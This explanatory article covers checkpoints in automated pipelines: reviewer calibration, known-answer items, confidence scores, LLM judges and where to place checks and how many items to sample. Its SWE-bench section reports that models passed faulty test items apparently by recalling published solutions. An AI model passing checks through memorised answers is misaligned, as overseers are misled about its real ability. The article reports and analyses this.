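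*From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial with clinicians, found no clear benefit from deciding first. Clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis at the start did 9.9 percentage points better than those using conventional resources, and clinicians who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's did 6.8 points better. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.22). The trial measured the overall quality of diagnosis, not how often clinicians accepted wrong advice, so deciding first might still help when the AI is wrong, which is when a checkpoint matters most.

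A reviewer who has to work out each answer independently does nearly the whole job again, which removes much of the reason for automating it. The trial doesn't capture this extra work. The reviewers in He and colleagues' study already had twice as many pull requests as before, so this would be practical for only a small share of the code.

Warnings on individual cases require less work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested them on 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT about six patients. The researchers had deliberately put serious errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers derived the accuracy ratings from those of three LLMs. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher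 than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That result is promising but may not carry over to a pipeline where errors are rare. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a red light was often justified. If only 1% were wrong, most warnings could be false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore them. A green light on a wrong answer could also worsen automation bias, and this is more likely if the three LLMs miss the same errors.

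Dividing the work may help more than adding information. In both of their analyses, Vaccaro and colleagues found better average results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. The 2024 result came from only three experiments and was not statistically significant. The association was significant in the newer analysis, but the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. In Takano's pipeline, for example, software could highlight every phrase that differs from the original résumé, and the reviewer could decide whether each change was fair. Takano proposes such a tool but hasn't tested it.

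Rare errors have proved harder to deal with. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the prevalence effect with seven changes to the task, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only change that helped people find more rare targets was adding short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. In a pipeline, seeded test items with known answers could provide such practice. However, the bursts also made people report more targets that weren't there, so reviewers given this practice might catch more errors but hold up more correct work.

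## How are reviewers and confidence scores calibrated?

Two reviewers with the same instructions can reach different verdicts, so a checkpoint's result may depend on who does the review. Suppose a shop's pipeline writes product descriptions from a spreadsheet, and reviewers must flag any claim the spreadsheet doesn't support. The spreadsheet gives a sleeping bag's lower temperature limit as −5°C, and the description calls the bag "suitable for winter camping". One reviewer flags the phrase and another passes it.

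Reviewer calibration usually runs in a cycle. The team writes down its criteria, with examples, and everyone rates the same items separately. The team then compares the ratings, discusses the disagreements and rewrites any criterion that caused them. In this case, it might add that "winter" requires a limit of −10°C or lower. The reviewers then rate a fresh set of items, because they would remember what the group decided about the old ones.

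Reviewers have to rate independently for this to work. A reviewer who sees a colleague's verdict first may adopt it, as many of the radiologists did with the suggested ratings, and the team would not learn that its criterion was vague.

### Agreement beyond chance

Reviewers can agree most of the time just because most items are correct. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two reviewers, allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

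kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In this invented example, two reviewers check the same 100 pages:

| | B flags the page | B passes the page |
|---|---|---|
| A flags the page | 15 | 5 |
| A passes the page | 10 | 70 |

Reviewers A and B agree on 85 of 100 pages. A flags 20% of the pages and B flags 25%. If they had flagged pages at random at those rates, both would have flagged 5% (0.20 × 0.25) and both would have passed 60% (0.80 × 0.75), for an expected agreement of 65%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57.

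When errors are rare, the raw percentage of agreement can rise while kappa falls. If two reviewers each flag three pages out of 100 and have only one flagged page in common, they agree on 96 pages and kappa is 0.31. If reviewer A flags three pages and reviewer B passes everything without reading it, they agree on 97 pages, but kappa is 0. With so few flagged pages, one more or one fewer in common would change kappa a lot, so a calibration set should contain more errors than ordinary work does.

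Even a perfect kappa doesn't show that the reviewers are right. At the shop whose template labelled weights in pounds as "kg", two reviewers told to check each page's number against the supplier's spreadsheet might both flag the same ten mistyped numbers and pass the other 90 pages. Their kappa would be 1, but all 100 pages would have the wrong weight.

### Google's search quality raters

Google relies on written guidelines to align its reviewers. About 14,000 external raters use the same guidelines and try to represent searchers in their own region, according to Google's overview of the process, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2022).

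The raters give two main kinds of rating. Page Quality measures how well a page serves its purpose and how far people can trust it, while Needs Met measures how well a result satisfies a particular search. An excellent page about jaguars, the animal, would get a high Page Quality rating but a low Needs Met rating if the search was for a Jaguar car dealer.

Unclear definitions cause disagreement here too. In a November update, Google (2023) simplified the definitions on the Needs Met scale, removed outdated examples and expanded the guidance on forum pages.

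Raters often work on side-by-side tests, comparing results from the current search engine with those from a proposed version. Google uses the ratings to measure how well its systems work, and says they don't directly affect how a page appears in search. If raters preferred the new version for 300 of 500 searches, that would be evidence for adopting it, but a low rating for one shop's page would not directly lower that page's ranking. Raters also label information for Google, such as the language of a page.

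The indirect effects of a rating are less clear. *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, an article by the search optimisation firm Zyppy, lists three uses of ratings that Google has disclosed, including giving its algorithms examples of good and bad results. Marie Haynes, a search consultant, writes that Google used to say it did not train its ranking systems on rater data, but that this may have changed. If Google does now train on this data, one rating could slightly affect many similar pages.

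Shared guidelines also spread their own mistakes to every rater. If the guidelines wrongly favoured long pages, 14,000 raters would agree that longer results were better, and each test would appear to confirm it. To discover the problem, Google would need evidence that doesn't depend on the guidelines, such as whether searchers come back more often.

### Threats that aren't there

Known-answer items let a team measure reviewers' accuracy rather than their agreement with each other. The team mixes these items into the ordinary work and counts how many each reviewer gets right. A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of wrong items they flag, and their specificity is the share of correct items they pass. The team needs to include both kinds of item, because if it planted only errors, a reviewer could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

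Many airports use threat image projection (TIP), which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of these images. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

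A high score means less if the test images look artificial. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 images. After the researchers corrected for how they chose the sample, 34% of images seemed to have a badly placed or angled threat or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners had found the threat in all of those images and in 88% of images overall, they would have found it in only about 82% of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that screeners might learn to look for artefacts instead of weapons.

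These problems were much more common when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray (65%) than inside a bag (8%). The screeners agreed well about whether a threat was in an impossible place, with a reliability of 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was only 0.04 for whether a threat looked distorted. This may be partly because the screeners rarely reported distortion, since rare ratings can lower this measure, just as they can lower kappa.

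The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also uses TIP, and replaces images that are too easy and reassesses those that screeners often miss. But GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the US government's audit office, found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP results in 2013. One reason was that the TSA had switched the system off on some new X-ray machines because of incompatible software. Without those results, the TSA could not confirm that screeners with low scores had retrained, as they are supposed to.

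The agency also sent people through checkpoints with hidden prohibited items. When a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than they had with testers recruited locally. The earlier scores were probably too high because local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers screeners wouldn't recognise.

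Errors planted for calibration also pose a risk to the pipeline's owner, because they look like ordinary work and will be published unless someone removes them before the next step.

### Practice with frequent errors

Known-answer items can also change how reviewers behave. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) tested how practice with frequent targets, like the short bursts in his earlier study, affects later work. He collected more than 300,000 judgments from 803 people on whether photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole.

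People judged images in blocks of 80, with or without feedback after each answer. Either 50% or 20% of the images in a block showed melanoma. After a block with feedback, people were more willing to report melanoma in the next block if melanomas had been frequent, and less willing if they had been rarer. Blocks without feedback had no significant effect on the next block. The effect of blocks with feedback lasted throughout the next block, and a longer delay between blocks did not significantly weaken it.

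People needed less evidence to report melanoma, so they found more melanomas but also reported more harmless moles. They did not generally get better at telling the two apart. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known-answer trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each image.

Whether catching more errors justifies more false alarms depends on how rare errors are and how serious they are. Suppose practice raises a reviewer's sensitivity from 60% to 75% but also raises the share of correct items the reviewer flags from 2% to 6%. In a batch of 10,000 items with 100 errors, the reviewer catches 15 more errors and flags 396 more correct items. A hospital checking medicine doses might accept about 26 more false alarms for each extra error caught, but a shop checking product descriptions probably would not.

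A newer experiment improved detection without raising false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar-looking Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. They found more Ts when given 50 extra trials with feedback, whether these came in one burst or were scattered through the task, with a T in every scattered trial. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Scattered items are easier to fit into real work, and they let the team notice when a reviewer's performance drops during a shift. A T is a much clearer target than a melanoma or a misleading sentence, which may explain why false alarms didn't rise.

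When people searched for both Ts and Os but every known-answer trial contained a T, they improved only at finding Ts. A team that plants only wrong prices can therefore expect its reviewers to improve little at spotting invented product features.

Feedback on the ordinary work can make reviewers less likely to flag rare errors. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the tendency to answer "nothing here" when targets are rare was stronger in studies that gave feedback after every trial. This is probably because almost all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Most of the comparisons were between different studies, which may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with Wolfe's experiment. Reviewers can instead get feedback on known-answer items that often contain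 errors, so that they don't learn to expect none.

### When the answer key is wrong

Known-answer items are only as reliable as their answers. SWE-bench Verified, a test of AI programming that OpenAI released in 2024, shows how hard it is to write a correct answer key. Each of its 500 problems describes a real fault in open-source software, which an AI model tries to repair. The answer key is a set of tests that the model can't see, and a repair counts as correct only if the repaired program passes all of them.

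To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three expert programmers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, then kept 500 that seemed fair. Two years later, it audited 138 of those 500 problems, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team verified any issue they found. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

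In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test passed only if the repair included a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the repairs of two other faults.

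The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If nobody could pass those, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. Some models did pass faulty problems, possibly because they had seen the answers. The problems and their solutions were public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one, it mentioned a setting that the tests required, which it had learned about from the software's release notes.

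The same thing can happen with human reviewers. If the answer key is wrong on five of 100 planted items, a perfect reviewer scores 95 and someone who has memorised the key scores 100. If reviewers get feedback based on the key, the perfect reviewer may also start copying its mistakes. The team should therefore let reviewers challenge the key and replace the items regularly.

The audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that reject correct repairs. Tests that accept bad repairs are more likely to be among the 362 problems it left out. Similarly, a team that rechecks its answer key only when reviewers disagree with it will miss wrong answers that the reviewers agree with.

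OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

### Confidence scores

Developers can check a system's confidence scores against known answers in much the same way. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The developers sort items into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of items:

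expected calibration error = sum over groups of (items in group / all items) × |share right − average confidence|

Here are the results for an imaginary invoice reader that processed 1,000 invoices:

| Stated confidence | Invoices | Share right | Gap | Wrong invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 88% | 7 points | 72 |
| 80% | 300 | 76% | 4 points | 72 |
| 60% | 100 | 62% | 2 points | 38 |

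The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 2, or 5.6 percentage points.

A confidence threshold determines which invoices go to a person. With a threshold of 90%, staff check the 400 invoices in the lower two groups, which contain 110 of the 182 errors. The other 72 errors, or 40%, pass through unchecked. If the 95% scores had been accurate, only 30 errors would have passed through unchecked.

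The threshold should depend on costs. If a person's check costs $2 and always finds the error, and a missed error costs $40, checking saves money when the chance of an error is above 5%. The owner of the invoice reader might therefore skip checking invoices with 95% confidence. But 12% of them are wrong, so each unchecked one costs $4.80 on average, more than twice the price of a check.

Developers can recalibrate the scores against the measured results, so that a score of 95% becomes 88%. The owner would then see that no group meets the 90% threshold and that people should check everything. Recalibration wouldn't help find the 72 wrong invoices among the 600, because all 600 would still have the same score.

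For the same reason, scores can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. This system is right on 81.8% of all invoices. If it gave every invoice a confidence of 81.8%, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help reviewers decide which invoices to check. To be useful for review, scores also have to be lower on wrong items than on right ones.

### How well language models know when they are wrong

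A program can measure a language model's confidence in several ways, some more reliable than others. It can read the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, prompt the model for a percentage, or repeat the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back.

Further training can damage the first of these signals. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 measured calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model's calibration error rose from 0.7 percentage points after its initial training on text to 7.4 points after the further training that made it a more helpful assistant.

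OpenAI used the questions in SimpleQA, its 2024 benchmark, to compare models' stated confidence with their accuracy. The models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated it. Asking the same question repeatedly gave a better signal for o1-preview, the strongest model at the time, because the accuracy of its most frequent answers roughly matched how often it gave them. However, repeated asking takes far more computation and can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

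In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that common tests encourage models to guess. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess can only help. They proposed telling the model a confidence threshold t and scoring a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect p − 9(1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero only if p is more than 90%. A pipeline could use such a rule to decide when to pass an item to a person.

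The GPT-4 and SimpleQA results come from older models, and newer ones may be better or worse calibrated. Calibration also depends on the material, so a team has to measure it on its own invoices or web pages.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for whether a human reviewer would do better than the system. Learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a system to choose between its own answer and a reviewer's, using records of how both did on similar items.

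For example, suppose an accounts pipeline handles 1,000 blurred scans and 1,000 contracts. Its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated.

| Item | System right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred scans | 80% | 75% |
| Contracts | 90% | 99% |

If the system handles everything, it makes 300 errors. With a threshold of 85%, it passes the scans to people and keeps the contracts, and the total rises to 350. A system that has learned to defer keeps the scans and passes the contracts to people. It makes 200 errors on the scans and people make 10 on the contracts, for a total of 210.

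The threshold fails here even though the scores are accurate, because the items that are difficult for the system are also difficult for people. But learning to defer requires a reliable answer key and past items that people judged without seeing the system's answer. The system may also need retraining when the reviewers change. In the example, a new employee who gets only 85% of the contracts right would do worse than the system.

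### Correcting an automatic judge

Many developers use one LLM to judge the output of another, because people can't read all of it. The judge misses some errors and flags some correct items, so the share it flags is a biased estimate of the error rate. If people check a sample, the developers can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and correct for the bias.

The judge flags some items that are really wrong and some that are correct:

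flagged share = sensitivity × true error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true error rate)

Solving this for the true error rate gives

true error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 12% of items. The true error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. In a batch of 10,000 items, about 933 would be wrong. The judge would flag 747 of them and 453 of the 9,067 correct items, for a total of 1,200, or 12%.

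The formula also works for human reviewers. The reviewer who missed 40% of errors found six errors in a sample of 2,000 pages, an apparent error rate of 0.3%. With a sensitivity of 60% and no false alarms, the corrected rate is 0.3% / 0.6, or 0.5%, which was the true rate.

Because most items are correct, a small mistake in the measured specificity can change the estimated error rate a lot. If people measured specificity on 200 correct items and got 95%, the real value could easily be from 92% to 98%. The estimated error rate would then range from 5.6% to 12.8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends reporting a confidence interval with the estimate and proposes a way to choose the sample so that the interval is narrower.

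*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a weak judge makes the correction unstable. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, the denominator is only 0.10, so an increase in the flagged share from 46% to 47% raises the estimated error rate from 10% to 20%. If the judge guesses at random, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) explicitly assumes that the judge does better than random guessing.

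### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine many cheap machine judgments with a few reliable human ones. In its basic form, it takes the judge's average over all items and adds the average difference between the human and the judge on the sample:

estimate = judge's average on all items + (human average on sample − judge's average on sample)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 items. People check another 500 randomly chosen items and find that 9% are wrong, while the judge flags 11.6% of those 500. The judge was 2.6 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for all items is 12 − 2.6, or 9.4%. The same method works for scores and other measurements, such as the average number of unsupported claims per résumé.

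A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human average on sample + weight × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on sample)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. PPI++ uses the weight that makes the estimate as precise as possible. Given the judge's accuracy in this example, the best weight is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 9.2%. The margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the human sample alone. The judge's 10,000 judgments add about as much precision as having people check another 380 items, though most of the precision still comes from the human sample.

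The older formula's one practical advantage is that developers can reuse a judge's measured sensitivity and specificity for a different model, provided the judge is equally accurate on that model's output. PPI++ requires a new human-checked sample for each model, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The new sample costs more, but it avoids the assumption of equal accuracy, which often looks doubtful. A better model may make fewer obvious errors, so the judge may miss a larger share of those that remain.

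### When the sample is unrepresentative

Both methods assume that the human-checked items are like the rest. Planted errors provide known answers, but if they are more obvious than real errors, they make the judge seem more sensitive than it is. Suppose a judge catches 80% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones. If it flags 12% of items and its specificity is 95%, the formula gives an error rate of 9.3% when the true rate is 15.6%.

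Estimating the error rate from items that people checked for another reason can also give a misleading result. In the invoice example, staff checked only the 400 invoices with low confidence scores, and 27.5% of those were wrong, compared with 18.2% of all invoices. If the owner treated the 400 as a random sample, the estimate would be about 1.5 times the true error rate. If the owner counted the errors staff had found and assumed the rest were 95% accurate, as their scores indicated, the estimate would be 14%, which is too low.

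The owner can fix this by also sending a random tenth of the confident invoices to staff. Those 60 invoices would contain about seven errors. Because staff check only one in ten of the confident invoices, each error counts as ten, which gives an estimate of about 70 for the group. The search engine gave extra weight to clicks on results that few people saw in the same way. Adding the 110 errors in the other groups gives about 180, close to the true total of 182. The estimate for the confident group would vary a lot between samples of 60, but it would not be consistently too high or too low.

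Weighting can't correct for the absence of items that had no chance of entering the sample. If staff check only invoices in English, their results don't measure the judge's accuracy on German ones. A sample from last month also can't reveal a fault introduced yesterday.

Neither method corrects mistakes in the human answers. If 9.3% of items are wrong but the people checking the sample miss a fifth of the errors, the estimate from prediction-powered inference will settle at about 7.5%, however many items they check.

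## Where should checks be placed, and how many items must they cover?

Later steps in a pipeline can hide an error from even a well-calibrated reviewer, so the value of a check depends partly on where it is placed.

*The Hallucination Snowball* tests this directly. Its four LLM agents answered questions about companies' accounts. The first took figures from official filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth reviewed it. Right after the first step, the researchers planted 346 wrong numbers across 140 questions, mostly by shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious figures in each agent's output without knowing the correct ones, while a simple matching program that had the correct figures searched the same texts.

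| Output checked | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Step 2: calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Step 3: written report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Step 4: reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the decline came when figures turned into calculations and then into prose. The last agent only edited the text, so it made little difference.

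A second experiment tested where to place the check. One version of the pipeline had no check, another ran the matching program after the last step, and a third ran it as an automatic gate at each of the three handovers.

| Version | Planted errors that survived | Reports free of planted errors | Rated quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| Check at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
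| Gates between steps | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

This comparison puts late checks at a disadvantage because the end check could report errors but not correct them. The 2.3-point gap between the first two rows is therefore probably due to chance, and the experiment compares correcting errors early with not correcting them at all. In the first experiment, the program still found 67.1% of the errors in the final text, so an end check that could send reports back might have removed many of them. The gates' lead would then probably have been much smaller than 42 points. The researchers also planted every error before the first gate, so the later gates had no new errors to catch.

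The first gate caught 75.4% of the planted errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. Catching an error did not always remove it. Each gate attached a note with the correct figure, but the next agent often repeated the wrong one. After the first gate, 70.2% of the errors were still in the calculations, compared with 92.2% without checks. The second gate flagged many of the same errors again, and only 24.6% reached the written report, compared with 65.9% without checks. Nobody tested the first gate alone, so the later gates may have helped by repeating its warnings, even though they caught few new errors.

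These figures also show that the 89.3% escape rate at the last hand-over, mentioned earlier, overstates how often the third gate missed errors. The gate caught 10.7% of all 346 planted errors, but only 24.6% were still in the text by then, so it caught about 44% of those remaining. On the same basis, the first two gates caught about 78% and 74%. Errors become harder to catch at later gates, but less steeply than the published rates suggest.

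The gates had the correct figures to compare with, which many real pipelines lack, and the paper did not test errors smaller than 5%. The paper also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a separate test, the strongest model, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0% of the errors at step one without reference figures, compared with 72.0% for GPT-4o.

In about a third of the 266 cases where a gate intervened, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one did not replace it. The resulting gaps in the reports may explain the drop in rated quality. The rating measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false number could score well. Ratings also differed by 0.28 points between the two versions without corrections, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

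### Placing inspectors on a production line

Manufacturers have had to decide where to place checks for much longer. *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011) reviews about fifty years of research on the problem. Inspecting after every workstation minimizes scrap and rework, because no one wastes work on a part that is already faulty. But each inspection takes staff, time and floor space. Most of the models in the review minimize the total cost of the arrangement, including the cost of faulty products that reach customers.

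A common result is that a station should inspect every item or none. Lindsay and Bishop's 1964 paper, *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, proved a version of it. Suppose checking an item after step one costs $2, and catching an error there saves $30 of later work. If 10% of items are wrong, a check saves $3 on average, so it pays to check them all. If 5% are wrong, a check saves only $1.50 on average, so it is better to check none. Checking half gives half the gain or half the loss, so it is never the best choice.

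If the reviewer in this example catches only half of the errors, a check saves just $1.50 even when 10% of items are wrong, so it no longer pays for itself. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* found that an inspector's average error rate can strongly affect how many inspection stations a line should have and where they should go, while variation around that average had little effect. A team planning checkpoints therefore needs to measure its reviewers' average catch rate more than their day-to-day variation.

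The older models also leave out queues. *Optimal inspection effort and scheduling for a manufacturing process with repair* (1995) argues that the traditional calculation ignores the extra load that inspection and repair put on the production system. A check that is worthwhile for each item can still halt a pipeline if there are too few reviewers. Software companies have this problem when their code grows faster than the number of people who can review it.

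The best arrangement of inspectors quickly becomes hard to find as stations are added, because each station can have an inspector or not, which doubles the number of possible arrangements. Eighteen stations allow 262,144. Shetwan and colleagues found that trying every arrangement was of limited use beyond that size, and wrote a faster method that finds a good arrangement, though not necessarily the best one.

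Checks can also show which step needs fixing. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates how far back from the final result anyone can trace a fault if each step blurs the evidence. In one example, a factory tests 10,000 finished silicon wafers and at most 85% of the signal survives each step. The results can then reveal faults up to about 47 steps back, so a line with 50 steps needs at least one check along the way. If 90% survives, the limit is 72 steps and the final test is enough. Testing ten times as many wafers would extend the 47 steps by only about 14, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

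Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks give the best worst case if every step blurs the evidence equally. Checks should be closer together around steps that blur it more. The financial pipeline loosely fits this advice, since the matching program's detection rate fell most when raw figures became calculations.

A late check is still necessary because some faults exist only in the finished work, such as a contradiction between two sections of a report that are each plausible alone. Emadi gives the examples of a component that nobody can test until it is assembled and a step in a proof that looks wrong but is valid in context. The last steps also introduce errors that no earlier check can catch. It makes sense to compare facts with their sources early, while they are still easy to match, and to use the final check for questions about the work as a whole.

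### How large a sample must be

The all-or-none rule assumes that the owner knows the error rate. But the owner often wants to find out whether a new fault has appeared, and can do that by checking a sample.

Suppose a fault affects a share p of items, and a reviewer who sees an affected item recognises it with probability d. Each randomly chosen item reveals the fault with probability p × d, so the chance that n items all fail to reveal it is

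chance of missing the fault = (1 − p × d)^n

For a 95% chance of finding the fault, this has to be 5% or less, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × d)

If a fault affects 1 item in 100, a reviewer who always recognises it must check 299 randomly chosen items to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. A reviewer who recognises it half the time must check 598.

| Items with the fault | Sample if the reviewer always recognises it | Sample if the reviewer recognises it half the time |
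|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,914 |

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by p × d.

The size of the batch hardly affects how many pages must be checked, unless the batch is small. A sample of 299 works as well for ten million pages as for a hundred thousand. For a batch of 1,000 pages with ten faulty ones, a sample of about 260 is enough, because it covers about a quarter of the batch.

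Doubling the sample makes up for a reviewer who misses half of the faulty items at random, but it does not help if the reviewer never recognises a particular fault, as might happen with the product pages that labelled pounds as "kg".

A batch can also contain many errors even when a sample from it contains none. If a perfect reviewer finds nothing wrong in 299 items, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all items are wrong. In a batch of 200,000 pages, almost 2,000 could still be wrong.

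### Random, risk-based and stratified samples

A random sample gives every item the same chance of selection. A risk-based sample concentrates on items that seem likely to be wrong or whose errors would cause serious harm. For a stratified sample, the team divides the items into groups and draws a set number from each.

Suppose a pipeline produces 10,000 pages a day. Of these, 1,000 come from a new template and have a 5% error rate, and the other 9,000 are routine and have a 0.2% error rate. That makes 50 errors in the first group and 18 in the second. A reviewer who catches every error on the pages they check has time for 500 pages. The last column shows how well each sample would reveal a new fault in 1% of the routine pages.

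| Sample | New-template pages | Routine pages | Errors found, on average | Chance of finding the new fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 50 | about 450 | 3.4 | 99% |
| Risk-based | 500 | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| Stratified, mostly new template | 400 | 100 | 20.2 | 63% |
| Stratified, mostly routine | 175 | 325 | 9.4 | 96% |

The risk-based sample finds the most errors but gives no information about 90% of the pages. It also depends on someone guessing correctly where the risk is. At CrowdStrike, an input field that had worked for five months would probably not have been anyone's first choice for extra checks.

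A stratified sample includes items from every group. It can also give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate if the team weights each group's error rate by the group's size. The version with 175 and 325 pages has a margin of error about a quarter narrower than the random sample's and finds nearly three times as many errors.

Stratifying helps most with rare kinds of item. In the earlier example, where a rule failed on 50 pages with an apostrophe in the title, a random sample would have needed about 11,600 of the 200,000 pages for a 95% chance of including one of them. If the team had grouped titles by the kinds of characters in them, checking five pages from the apostrophe group would have given a 97% chance of finding the fault, even with a reviewer who recognises it only half the time. But the team would have had to think of apostrophes in advance, so keeping part of the sample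 random protects against faults nobody thought of.

### How often to check

Between two checks, a new fault can spoil work without anyone knowing. Suppose a pipeline has a check every N items. A fault starts at a random moment, spoils a share q of the items after it, and has a probability d of being caught at each check. On average, N/2 items go through before the first check. It takes 1/d checks on average to catch the fault, so another 1/d − 1 full intervals pass after that:

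expected bad items = q × N × (1/d − 1/2)

If q is 2%, N is 10,000 and d is 80%, this comes to 0.02 × 10,000 × (1.25 − 0.5), or 150 bad items. A perfect check would reduce the number to 100. Checking twice as often with the same 80% chance would reduce it to 75 but double the reviewers' work.

For the same amount of work, the team can run a few large checks or many small ones. A sample of 80 items has about an 80% chance of including at least one item with a fault that affects 2% of items. The table shows different ways to spread the same effort, 80 reviewed items in every 10,000.

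| Check | Bad items if the fault spoils 2% | Bad items if the fault spoils everything |
|---|---|---|
| 800 items every 100,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 80 items every 10,000 | 150 | 5,000 |
| 8 items every 1,000 | 124 | 500 |
| 1 item every 125 | 124 | about 63 |

Small, frequent checks do at least as well against the minor fault and far better against the severe one. This holds only if the reviewer samples the most recent output and one wrong item is enough to start an investigation. In a pipeline that always gets 0.5% of its pages wrong, one bad page may be an ordinary random error, so the team would have to see several similar ones before suspecting a new fault.

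### From once a day to once per so many patients

The formula comes from medical laboratories, where machines test blood samples one after another. Staff check a machine by running a control, a sample whose correct value they know. For a long time, laboratories judged a checking scheme by its chance of rejecting a faulty run, which is the same whether they check once a day or ten times.

*Effect of analytical run length on quality-control (QC) performance* (Parvin and Gronowski, 1997) proposed a different measure, the average number of patient samples tested before the laboratory detects an error. It also proposed counting the samples with an unacceptably large error. *The impact of QC frequency on patient results* (Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin, 2008) explains the idea with two laboratories that both run controls every morning. One tests 100 patients a day and the other 200. If each machine breaks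 down at midday, the first laboratory produces 50 bad results before the next check and the second produces 100.

Some bad results do more harm than others. *System and Method for Analyzing a QC Strategy for Releasing Results* (Parvin and Yundt-Pacheco, 2015), a patent, separates errors that the laboratory can still correct from those that become final. When a check fails, staff typically retest the samples since the last check that passed. Errors from before the last passed check stay in patients' records, because that check seemed to clear them. In the example with 150 bad items, the patent's formulas give 120 correctible errors and 30 final ones.

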